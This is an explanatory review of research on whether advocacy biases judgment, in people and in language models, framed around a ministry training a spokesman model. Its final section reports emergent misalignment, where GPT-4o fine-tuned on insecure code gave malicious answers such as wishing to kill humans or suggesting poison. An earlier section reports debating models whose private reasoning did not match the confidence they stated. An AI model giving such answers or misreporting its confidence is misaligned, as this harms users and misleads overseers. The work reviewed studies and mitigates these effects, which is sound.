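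Choice made no difference to how students rated the fee rise afterwards. Those who had freely agreed to write for it gave it an average of 2.60, and those who had simply been told to gave it 2.66. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so even a small advantage for choice looks unlikely. The high-choice students did report feeling much freer to refuse (6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44), so the reminder had worked as intended.

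Writing the essay did soften students' opposition to the fee rise. Students who wrote about other topics rated the rise 2.14 on average, 0.26 standard deviations below the high-choice essay writers. Most of the laboratories had also asked about fees at least a week earlier. Since then, essay writers in both groups had moved about one point in favour of the rise, compared with 0.47 for students who wrote about other topics, so nearly half of the essay writers' movement would probably have happened without the essay. Five minutes of arguing for higher fees softened their opposition by about half a point on a nine-point scale, and they remained firmly opposed.

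This bears on the spokesman's position because the students knew their side was assigned, and many were given no choice about arguing it. Their views still shifted toward that side, as the one-sided search predicts. Dissonance could also explain the shift. Recent versions of the theory give more weight to the inconsistency itself than to free choice. Sleegers took this view in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, saying that the difference between the essays tends to support the theory's core hypothesis.

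In the study by Vaidis and colleagues, students who argued for the fee rise reported more discomfort and much more inner conflict while writing than those who wrote about other topics. The researchers count this against self-perception, which involves no discomfort. It isn't strong evidence for dissonance, though, because among high-choice essay writers, the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up least favourable to the fee rise. Discomfort also did not explain the difference in attitude between the two essay groups. Perhaps the strongest opponents disliked the task most and changed their minds least. The discomfort and the change of mind may also have had separate causes.

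The comparison is also limited because students in the third group spent their five minutes on other subjects and may not have thought about arguments for higher fees at all. Reading a list of such arguments might have changed their attitudes as much as writing the essay would have. Janis and King included listeners and readers for this reason, but Vaidis and colleagues had no such group. They also measured attitudes right after the essay, so nobody knows whether the half-point difference would have lasted a week.

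### The dispute over choice

Dissonance researchers replied that the low-choice group was not a proper comparison. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that its members rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. The objection is reasonable, because similar dissonance in both groups would explain why they changed by about the same amount.

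In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply for the replication team. They found nine earlier studies whose low-choice groups had felt even freer, yet the researchers behind all nine had read their results as support for the theory. They add that psychologists have never agreed on how little choice a low-choice group should have. Their reply shows that dissonance researchers accepted such groups when the results suited them, but not what would happen to people who really could not refuse.

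Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) made a related criticism in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, arguing that reminding people that they have a choice may add little, because consent forms and everyday life now give them a stronger sense of choice than they had decades ago. Sleegers and colleagues report that Pauer, Linne and Erb also reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had moved further toward supporting the fee rise. In the group that wrote about other topics, the relation was reversed. Sleegers and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation from an unplanned analysis. For example, a student with strong views on fees might both resist changing her mind and feel less free while writing.

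Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggested several other explanations, including the pandemic, the length of the essays and a short filler task at the start. The replicators reply that if students had blamed their unease on the pandemic, the difference between the two kinds of essay should also have disappeared. They add that if a few minutes of filler can eliminate the effect of choice, the effect would hardly ever appear outside a laboratory, since people are nearly always doing something beforehand.

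Sleegers and colleagues claim that the effect of choice is unreliable. They support this with a survey of 104 studies that used the same kind of essay. The median study had 13.5 people in each group, but a study would need 86 per group to have a good chance of detecting even a typical effect. None of the studies had registered its analyses in advance. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one procedure and others may still support it.

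With 13 or 14 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach about 0.8 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. One of the meta-analyses found an average of 0.81. If journals mostly published significant results, the published small studies would average about that much even if the real effect were much smaller. The old average is therefore a poor guide to the effect's size, though this doesn't prove that there was no effect.

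### What is left of the classic results

The finding that has held up best is that arguing for an assigned side shifts people's stated attitudes slightly toward it. Vaidis and colleagues found this shift whether they used a single question or the average of four, and also after removing students who had ignored the instructions. The shift is far smaller than earlier studies suggest.

The idea that being ordered to argue a case protects an advocate from believing it has lost most of its support. The replication didn't vary payment, so the claim that good pay protects her still rests on Festinger and Carlsmith's result, which came from 20 students per group. A ministry would be unwise to rely on it. The replication also didn't test the saying-is-believing effect, because the students weren't adapting their essays to an audience whose opinion they knew.

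One-sided search is the simplest explanation for the surviving result. It is also the easiest to imagine in a language model, because it requires neither discomfort nor a wish to agree with anyone. A model that has just written ten arguments for the closure still has them in its context when it predicts its next words. Researchers have tried a version of the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the influence of those arguments ends with the conversation, whereas advocacy training changes the model's weights, and no student in these experiments went through anything much like that.

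These experiments also measure attitudes, and an attitude to tuition fees has no correct value. A student who moves from 2.1 to 2.6 hasn't necessarily become less accurate, and she may have learned something from the arguments she found. The legal adviser needs to know whether people who argue one side become worse at estimating their chances of winning. Debaters and lawyers are better subjects for testing this, because they regularly argue assigned sides and someone eventually decides who won.

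## Whether professional advocates keep their judgment separate

The fisheries ministry will probably ask the lawyer arguing its arbitration how likely it is to lose. In doing so, the ministry assumes that a lawyer can argue a case as strongly as possible and still judge it accurately. Long practice at arguing assigned sides might make this possible, as might an incentive to be accurate, such as payment for correct answers.

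### Drawing lots for the sides

Practising lawyers' forecasts of their own cases lean toward their own side. Goodman-Delahunty and others found this in 2010, according to Spamann's *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020). But lawyers have some choice about whom they work for. A lawyer who already thinks the closure is legal may be more willing to take the ministry's case, so her optimism may have come before her advocacy.

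Random assignment removes this explanation. If a coin toss decides who argues for or against the closure, the two groups should start with the same views on average, so a later difference between them must come from the assigned side or from chance. When the draw is public, the advocates also know that being assigned a side is not evidence of that side's merits.

The method works even when nobody knows the right answer. If one group puts the chance of losing at 60 percent and the other at 30, at least one group is wrong. Spamann points out that the comparison doesn't show which, since one group could be accurate and the other responsible for the whole error. If both groups moved equally in opposite directions, each moved by only half the gap.

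### Forecasts and factual beliefs

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) ran the experiments in *Self-Persuasion* at debating tournaments because these already assign sides by lot. They surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, two in person and two online. Most were students, and the average debater had about two and a half years of experience. In each round the organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, and told each team whether to support or oppose it. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. They filled in a survey just before the first speech.

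For some questions, debaters estimated the probability that a claim helpful to one side was true. For the freedom of movement motion, one such claim was that more than 35 percent of Britons in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area did the UK more harm than good. Before they knew the motion, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion gave the claims that favoured it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did.

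Debaters also estimated the chance that the supporting side would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. This question is closer to what the ministry asks its lawyer. Their own debate didn't count, so their opinion of their own talent shouldn't have affected the answer. Supporters put this chance 5.9 points higher than opponents did.

Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. When Schwardmann and colleagues averaged these two effects with a much smaller one on charitable donations, the result was only 21 percent of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. They suspect that journals favoured large effects and that laboratory researchers picked topics likely to produce them. At the tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs varied by topic. It was 0.83 standard deviations on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but 0.28 in the opposite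 direction on seizing empty homes during a housing shortage. A ministry that measured the bias in one dispute therefore could not assume the same figure for the next.

The payment scheme allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy debaters lose by arguing a side. A debater's chance of winning a cash prize was one minus the squared error of her answer, so the average chance of winning is one minus the Brier score. In the online tournaments, the Brier score was about 0.345 for debaters and 0.307 for judges, who answered the same questions without a side to argue. Both groups would have done better by answering 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25. However, judges were not randomly assigned. They tend to be accomplished former debaters, so their greater knowledge may explain some of the difference.

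Spamann tested forecasts of a legal outcome among 391 students at two leading American law schools, who held mock Supreme Court hearings of *U.S. v. Newman* over six semesters. The case was about whether two fund managers had broken the law by trading on leaked company information. The students worked in groups of three, with one arguing for the government, one for the defendants and one acting as a justice. In most semesters they received their roles in class, read a short summary and argued for ten minutes. They then anonymously predicted who would win in the real Supreme Court.

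About 50 percent of the students who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 percent of those who argued against it and 40 percent of the justices. This gap of 30 points between the two sides, give or take 11, appeared within 40 minutes of students getting their roles. In the one semester when they learned their roles five days ahead, the gap was 29 points. Eigen and Listokin earlier found a similar bias among students who had typically spent more than 30 hours on a case. The bias evidently forms quickly, and there is no sign that it grows with more work on the case, though the five-day group was too small to provide much evidence on this.

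The 30 points are a difference in the share of students who predicted a government win. A typical student's probability estimate needn't have moved by 30 points, since going from 49 to 51 percent is enough to change a prediction. Spamann notes that the result could also occur if 70 percent of students were not biased at all. When he used the students' stated certainty instead of their yes-or-no predictions, the two sides still clearly differed.

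### Values and judgments of character

A lawyer could come to sympathise with the ministry's fishermen and still give an accurate forecast. To measure values as well as beliefs, Schwardmann and colleagues had debaters choose among nine ways to divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one aligned with a side of the motion. Before the debate, those assigned to support the motion chose splits that were on average only 0.1 of a step more favourable to it than those assigned to oppose it, a gap that could easily be chance. Debaters' own politics made a difference of almost 0.4 of a step, so the measure could detect differences in values. After the debate, the gap between the assigned sides was 0.2 of a step and statistically significant.

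Debaters therefore changed their minds about the facts and the likely winner more clearly than about which cause deserved their money. This is less convenient for the ministry than the opposite result would be, because it can use a lawyer who has no sympathy for the fishing industry but needs her forecast to be right. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the charity question was the last and most complicated in the survey, and online debaters may have rushed it. In the two in-person tournaments, supporters and opponents did differ in their donations, even before the debate.

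Melnikoff and Strohminger's *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people, mainly on moral judgment. Most involved a man called Harrison who was accused of a crime, usually embezzlement. Participants learned that they would prosecute or defend him in a game, then read about good and bad things he had done, such as carrying an old woman's groceries upstairs or throwing a plate at his girlfriend. They rated how much each act reflected "the deepest, most essential aspects" of who he was.

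In the first experiment, defenders rated Harrison's good acts 2.4 points higher than his bad ones, while prosecutors rated the good acts 0.6 points lower, a difference of about three points between the roles. The researchers had also told half of the participants that he was guilty of stealing $1.5 million and the other half that he was innocent. This information made a difference of about 1.5 points, roughly half the effect of the role participants played in the game.

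In several of the experiments, the effect appeared even though the researchers collected every answer before the advocacy began. One experiment compared people who would later play the prosecutor with people who learned the prosecutor's rules but knew they would never play. Only the second group thought Harrison more good than bad. Expecting to argue a side was apparently enough to produce the effect, so searching for arguments while writing or speaking cannot be the only cause.

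In each of the last two experiments, 200 practising lawyers imagined representing either a chemical company or the former employee it was suing over trade secrets. In the first of these, the employee's lawyers rated his good acts about 1.0 point higher than his bad ones, and the company's lawyers rated them about 0.5 points lower. The researchers also asked whether he had broken the law, whether he should be liable and what share of the $8.5 million claim he should pay if he lost. Only the question about breaking the law is factual, since the others depend partly on what a person thinks is fair. Across the ten experiments, Melnikoff and Strohminger report changes in beliefs about guilt and punishment as well as character.

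Melnikoff (2020) reports in *Reporting Summary* that the team excluded 16 percent of respondents for failing attention checks, and that everyone lived in the United States. The first eight experiments recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Playing a prosecutor online for a few minutes is very different from preparing an arbitration, and even the lawyers had only an imaginary client.

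### Money, warnings and experience

The debating and law-school experiments allow several comparisons between advocates with and without some protection against bias. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Possible protection | What advocates judged | Gap without it | Gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 50 euros instead of 5 | Facts | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Prize of 50 euros instead of 5 | Strength of the case | 9.0 | 5.0 |
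| An hour of debate | Facts | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| An hour of debate | Strength of the case | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Above-median debating experience | Facts | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| Above-median debating experience | Strength of the case | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Reminder to be neutral | Share predicting a government win | 31 | 26 |

Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the size of the prize in the online tournaments. The larger prize made no visible difference to factual beliefs. It reduced the gap in judging the strength of the case by about four points, but the true effect could be anything from a nine-point fall to a one-point rise. The experiment therefore didn't show that money helps, but money could still greatly improve the kind of forecast the ministry wants.

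Both sides heard the same arguments in the debate, and debaters could name more points for the opposing side afterwards, but the gaps changed too little to distinguish from chance. More experienced debaters showed a much smaller gap in factual beliefs, but not in judgments of the case's strength. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the smaller gap may arise because people who are less easily swayed by their own side stay in debating longer.

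Debate judges are also aware of the problem. At the online tournaments, they predicted that the two sides' ratings of the case would differ by 7.7 points, and the actual difference was 7.2.

Spamann added a sentence to the start of the survey for half the students in two semesters. It reminded those who had argued a side that they had been advocates, and said he now wanted their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". Reminded students were more likely to predict a government win, but the gap between the two sides' advocates was nearly as large as it was without the reminder. However, only 51 advocates saw the reminder, and Spamann acknowledges that the data can't rule out a sizeable effect.

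Melnikoff and Strohminger tried a stronger warning in their third experiment. They told participants that their role might bias them, that they had to avoid this, and that winning the game depended on judging Harrison accurately. Defenders still rated his good acts 1.5 points above his bad ones, while prosecutors rated them equally. This gap between roles was about half as large as in the first experiment, but the third experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

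In the final experiment, lawyers who correctly guessed whether the employee had stolen trade secrets entered a lottery for $200. The two sides' ratings of his character still differed by about 0.9 points. But the lottery rewarded a correct guess about the theft, and a rating of someone's deepest self can't be correct or incorrect. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of paying for accuracy than the debaters' forecasts are.

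Payment does help show whether advocates were just staying in character when they answered. A debater who privately thought her side was weak would have lost money on average by saying otherwise. Another experimental paper, *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people affiliated with an interested party gave consistent judgments in public and in private, and concluded that they believed their biased assessments. For people, then, the evidence suggests a real change of belief more than misreporting.

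Some more demanding methods have worked. Spamann cites an experiment by Babcock and others in which people wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and the bias disappeared. In another, by Schweizer, people estimated each probability behind a conclusion separately, then saw what the estimates implied together. Neither experiment involved lawyers or legal questions. The debaters and law students were still biased just after hearing an opponent's arguments, so perhaps people have to work out the weaknesses for themselves. The ministry could ask its lawyer for a written list of the ways it might lose before asking for a percentage estimate of its chances.

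### How long the bias lasts and how far it spreads

The longest follow-up in these experiments was one day. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again on the second day and found a gap of 4.1 points, about 80 percent of the gap right after the debates. The gap was nearly the same for motions from the day before, even though the debaters had since argued about something else. Spamann cites work by Engel and Glöckner in which the bias persisted after the role ended, but none of this shows what happens after a month.

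It also doesn't show what happens to someone who argues for the same side for years. Debaters get a new side every round, and a lawyer may represent a trawler company this year and a coastal state the next. A government spokesperson doesn't switch sides, and neither would a model trained on thousands of columns for one state. Repetition could increase the bias, or people could get better at discounting their own arguments. Schwardmann and colleagues list the effect of long-term persuasion goals as an open question.

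There is even less evidence on whether the bias spreads to other subjects. Prosecuting Harrison for fraud also changed how people interpreted his helping a neighbour with her groceries, so the bias went beyond the charge itself. In another of the ten experiments, people about to campaign against a stranger judged the stranger's honesty in a trivia quiz more harshly, although they had been told that the quiz was unrelated to the campaign. But these judgments were all about the person they would be arguing for or against. Nobody tested whether debaters who had defended one policy became more optimistic about other policies, or more overconfident in general. Both questions matter to the ministry if the model also advises it on border disputes and herring catches.

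These results don't show how advocacy training would affect the ministry's model, but the ministry could use the same method to find out. It could train one copy of a model to argue for the closure and another to argue for the neighbouring state, using material of equal quality and quantity. It could then ask both copies, without any role instructions, how likely the state is to lose. If one answered 35 percent and the other 60, the ministry would know before the tribunal ruled that at least one was wrong.

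## What arguing one side does to a model within a conversation

Suppose the press officer spends a morning with the model drafting columns that defend the closure. The legal adviser then asks, in the same conversation, how likely the state is to lose. The model's weights have not changed, but the columns are still in its context window, which is all the text the model takes in before it produces its next word. Several experiments show that such text can shift a model's answer.

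### The Putin essays

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran the psychologists' essay experiment on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Their first study had 150 conversations. GPT-4o wrote about 600 words in favour of Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, wrote against him in another 50, and wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve, in the 50 controls. Using the wording of human experiments, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" which side to take, but that they already had some essays of one kind and needed more of the other.

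The researchers then told GPT-4o that it had an unrelated task. They asked it not to base its answers on the essay and to give its "true perceptions" of Putin, which comes close to a neutral question. GPT-4o rated him from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that no rating could affect another.

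The ratings still shifted toward the side the essay took. In standard deviations from the overall average, the ratings were 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the control essay on statistics and −1.03 after a hostile one. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread within them, was 2.16 for the favourable essay against the control and 1.80 for the hostile one. The comparable figure in the 39-laboratory replication with students was 0.26.

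Lehr and colleagues call their effects large by human standards, but the comparison is misleading. The spread in the students' ratings reflects thousands of people with different politics, while the spread in GPT-4o's comes from one model answering the same question repeatedly. If its answers vary little, even a small move on the seven-point scale produces a large *d*. The effect sizes show that the shift is very reliable, not that GPT-4o changed its ratings eight times as much as a student would.

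The second study, of 900 conversations, tested whether choice matters. Half of the requests repeated the earlier wording. The other half told GPT-4o it "must" write a particular essay and added "I insist".

| Essay | Average rating when ordered | Average rating when offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

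Compared with writing the control essay, writing a favourable essay under orders raised the model's rating by 0.95 standard deviations, and writing one by "choice" raised it by 1.24. Hostile essays lowered it by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. The offer of a choice made the shift about a third larger, but most of the shift appeared without it. Better writing doesn't seem to explain the difference. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the quality and slant of all 600 essays about Putin, and the effect of choice hardly changed when they took those ratings into account.

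### Consistency or context

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has acquired something that functions like the human drive for consistency, and even like a sense of self, though they don't claim that it is conscious. Their argument relies on the second study. They accept that a model may rate Putin highly after 600 words of praise because favourable text tends to follow favourable text. But they see no reason why that tendency should grow when the prompt mentions a choice, whereas dissonance theory holds that choosing to write something makes people feel responsible for it.

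This simpler explanation accounts for all of the first study's results and for the shift under orders in the second. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) tested it in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* by repeating the first study three times. Sometimes the model wrote the essay, and sometimes the user pasted it in. The ratings followed the essay either way, even though a model that had only received an essay had no decision of its own to justify. This held whether the researchers used the ChatGPT website, sent their requests directly to the model, or put the entire exchange into one block of text.

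The result shows that the model's ratings can shift without it writing the essay, though writing may still add to the effect. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the test of choice, on which the claim about selfhood depends. They argue instead that every effect in a language model works through the context window, and that small changes of wording often alter a model's output for no deep reason. The objection has some force because the two sets of prompts differ in more than how much freedom they give the model. "I insist" also changes the tone, and only the "free" version mentions a shortage of essays. Using several different wordings of each would have made the test stronger. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues respond that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and that their new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

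Bem's self-perception theory suggests a third explanation, which accounts for the effect of choice without any drive for consistency. Someone who chooses to write a favourable essay about Putin probably admires him more than someone who writes it under orders. A model that has learned to predict human writing might well infer this, as an outside observer would, and so predict a higher rating of Putin from the writer who had a choice. Whether to call this an analogue of selfhood is partly a matter of definition. Hussain, Mata and Wulff argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that calling a model "just" a next-word predictor does not establish which mental capacities it lacks.

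GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice is also less humanlike than it looks, since choice made no difference to the students in the replication. GPT-4o behaved more like the students described in psychology textbooks, many of which were presumably in its training data.

### Do other models do the same?

If a drive for consistency comes with learning human language, it should appear in other models too. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) simulated three classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's dull tasks, using Google's Gemma 2 to play the characters. The plain model showed no attitude change in any of them. Change appeared only when the researchers made the model work through extra steps, such as listing a character's attitudes and beliefs, looking for a conflict between them and choosing a way to resolve it. They also had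 to adjust the scenes by hand until the effects were stable.

This counts against a general drive for consistency. It is weaker evidence against the simpler explanation. A character's praise for the dull task does stay in the text that the model reads, but a remark or two is much less text than a 600-word essay, and the same text also describes how tedious the task was. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) reports that several other models contradicted themselves on a test of dissonance, which is different from shifting toward the position argued in an essay.

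*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* supports the simpler explanation more directly because it involves no advocacy. GPT-4o rated the guilt of suspects in six criminal cases, and its final ratings were higher when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first. They were also higher when GPT-4o had already given a rating partway through. Similarly, when the adviser asks her question right after a column defending the closure, the ministry's side comes last.

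### Debating models that both expect to win

The adviser wants a forecast that can turn out wrong, but a rating of Putin has no correct value. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured something closer to such a forecast. Ten models, the newest from early 2025, held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds, and after every speech the model privately stated its chance of winning. If two well-calibrated opponents have the same information, their estimates should add up to about 100 percent.

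After their opening speeches, before seeing any of the other side's case, models gave themselves an average 72.9 percent chance of winning. After the final speech the average was 83.3 percent, so the two sides' estimates added up to about 167 percent. In 61.7 percent of these debates, both models ended above 75 percent. College debaters in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite were also overconfident, averaging 65 percent, but their answers varied far more.

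A model's confidence might be justified if it were better than its opponent, so each model also debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. Average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, average confidence started at 50.0 percent and rose to 57.1 percent.

The procedure may have contributed to the rise in confidence. Each model gave its figure just after writing its own speech, without seeing the opponent's speech from the same round. Its latest arguments were therefore unanswered and at the end of the context window, where the guilt ratings suggest they would have the most influence. The models were also still acting as debaters and, unlike the students at the debating tournaments, had nothing to lose by overstating their chances. Prasad and Nguyen found that the models'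 private reasoning sometimes did not match the figures they gave, so some of the overconfidence may be misreporting.

These figures measure confidence in winning the debate, not confidence that the motion is true. The two can differ, but for an arbitration the adviser mostly wants to know how likely her state is to win. A model that has been arguing her state's side seems a poor choice for that estimate.

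### Arguing for what the model already favours

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that a model's earlier views affect how well it argues, which suggests that it does not simply take on whatever side it argues. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times and again in different words, and the researchers kept the 145 questions on which all the models held a steady position. The models then debated both sides before a weaker model acting as judge, and they won more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand.

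This seems to support the role view, on which a model keeps its own assessment while arguing another, but it could also mean that the judge shared the debaters' views. Language models learn from similar text and may well agree on moral dilemmas, so the side they favour could win whoever argued it. Another result supports this second explanation. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, it tended to rate the argument against the model's own position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Arguments for the model's own position won more debates despite tending to be rated weaker, which suggests that the judge already leaned toward their conclusion.

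If models really are more persuasive when they already agree with the position they argue, reinforcement learning that rewards persuasive columns would also indirectly reward a model for coming to favour the ministry's case. Carro and colleagues did no training, so their experiment doesn't show that this would happen.

### The argument from people to models

The case for expecting the same of models as of people has three steps:

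1. Arguing an assigned side shifts people's judgment toward it.
2. The cause of that shift has a counterpart in language models.
3. Training a model to argue for a state will therefore shift the model's judgment toward that state.

The first premise has good support from the experiments on students and debaters, although the shifts were modest.

Whether the second premise holds depends on which cause is meant. None of these experiments shows that a model feels the discomfort on which Festinger's theory relies. Self-perception may have a counterpart, if a model infers what sort of person wrote the text so far. Shared reality might have one too, if GPT-4o took the request for a favourable essay as a sign that the user admired Putin. Partly to prevent this, Lehr and colleagues told it to give its true perceptions, but it is hard to know whether the instruction worked. One-sided search has the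 clearest counterpart, because the model's own arguments are still in its context window. So the second premise is at least partly true within a conversation.

The conclusion, however, is about training, so it also requires that the effect of arguing carry over from the conversation to the weights. In people, memory carries the effect forward, and most of the debaters' bias about the facts lasted until the next day. A model has no such memory of an ordinary chat. The next conversation starts from the same weights and without the columns, so the shift disappears.

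Training, by contrast, changes the model's weights, so its effects can appear in every later conversation, even when the context contains no column. What changes depends on the training examples and rewards, not on the experience of having argued. The model's forecasts might stay the same, or they might move much further than an essay in the context window would move them. Neither the Putin essays nor the human experiments show which outcome the ministry should expect, but they are a reason to run the test.

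The two kinds of shift might still interact. A model trained on columns learns to predict each word from the advocacy before it, which could increase the effect of earlier advocacy on later text. Suppose the original model's estimate of the chance of losing is 60 percent in a new conversation and 50 percent after drafting columns. The trained model's estimate might also be 60 percent in a new conversation, but 35 percent after drafting columns. A ministry that tested only new conversations would miss this change, so it should ask the neutral question in both settings, before and after training.

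### Asking in the same session

The adviser can avoid most of the problem by opening a new conversation. She also has to remove the spokesman's system prompt and switch off any feature that carries information between conversations, as Lehr and colleagues did with ChatGPT's memory. If she uses an AI agent that keeps notes on its earlier work for the press office, she has to keep those notes out of the new conversation too. Telling the model to disregard the columns is not enough, since GPT-4o's ratings followed its essays despite such an instruction.

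A new conversation doesn't help if she pastes the ministry's column into it, because an essay from the user also shifts the ratings. If the model needs documents, she should include the neighbour's arguments at similar length. She should then ask again in another new conversation with the documents in reverse order. If one order gives a 45 percent chance of losing and the other 65, the order accounts for up to 20 points, and she shouldn't put much trust in either figure on its own.

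She should also keep the original model for comparison. If it gives 60 percent in a clean conversation and the trained model gives 30 percent in an identical one, the context window can't explain the difference, and the ministry has to examine what the training did to the weights.

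## How narrow training can change a model broadly

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of one narrow task sometimes changes how it answers unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when the examples are bad and the broad change is harmful. If training on a ministry's columns had a similar effect, the legal adviser could get worse forecasts even though nobody had trained the model on forecasts.

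### Insecure code and the security course

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, discovered the effect by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They collected 6,000 programming requests, such as "Write a function that copies a file", and paired each with code that contained a security flaw. The examples did not mention the flaws. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples, then asked it open-ended questions about other subjects. When they asked for its wish, the model said it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. When they posed as a user who was fed up with their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

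In the original experiment, the model gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The lower figure is fairer because the researchers had picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. GPT-4o without this training almost never answered that way. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. The fisheries ministry's 5,000 replies to journalists would be closer in size to the larger set.

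In one control, a model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no broad misalignment. In the other, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, such as a security course. Broad misalignment did not arise there either, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The flawed code was nearly identical to that in the original experiment and only the apparent reason for writing it differed, so learning to write flawed code cannot explain the broad misalignment.

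*Nature* published an expanded version in January 2026. In the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute called its methods sound and pointed to added checks with other kinds of "evil" data.

### A persona already in the model

The leading explanation is that training strengthens a persona, a character or speaker whose manner and views the model reproduces. Because a model is trained on much of the internet, it can reproduce swindlers, saboteurs and comic-book villains as well as helpful assistants. Someone who adds security holes to a client's program without disclosing them is probably malicious, whereas the same code written for a class probably comes from a teacher. Training a model to write the undisclosed holes may therefore strengthen its representation of a malicious writer, which could also make its answers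 malicious on unrelated subjects such as marriage.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a second network to break GPT-4o's activations into many separate features. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text, and boosting it in the original model pushed the model toward misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended this work to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Boosting single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back to nearly normal. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

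Nadaf's experiment is a stricter test because it locates the persona before any bad training. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first writes a response under a neutral system prompt. It then reads that response twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious. The response is identical both times, so any difference in the activations comes from the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences for code, medicine, finance and sports, and for each subject kept the few directions that accounted for most of them. The directions from the four subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random directions would overlap by less than 0.001.

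These shared directions form a subspace, and it is possible to remove it from the model's activations with

*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*,

where *h* is the list of activations and the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. Nadaf applied this at every step while fine-tuning the model to give reckless advice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 27.7 percent of unrelated questions. With the persona subspace removed, the rate was zero, and with a random subspace of the same size removed, it was 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, which had received no bad training, also made it misaligned. The rate rose with the dose and reached 45.4 percent, while a random direction of equal strength did nothing.

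The result comes from one fairly small model. With the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the reckless advice it was being trained to give. The procedure may therefore have prevented the model from portraying a bad character at all, rather than just stopping that character from spreading beyond the training task. Removing the directions after training instead eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Either the trained model had other ways to produce the same behaviour, or removal is less effective at that stage.

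A rival explanation, which doesn't involve personas, is that training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect other behaviour, so the model changes broadly as a by-product. The two explanations imply different risks for the ministry. If personas are responsible, the risk depends on what the columns imply about their writer, whereas under the by-product explanation even a scrupulous set of columns could disturb the forecasts.

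Evidence from harmless training data is mixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more broad misalignment, but those with the most upvotes also caused some. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, paired 12 of their 13 datasets with benign controls that had the same prompts but well-behaved answers. These controls had almost no effect. Overall, this favours the view that broad misalignment depends mostly on the content of the answers.

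### When it appears, and in which models

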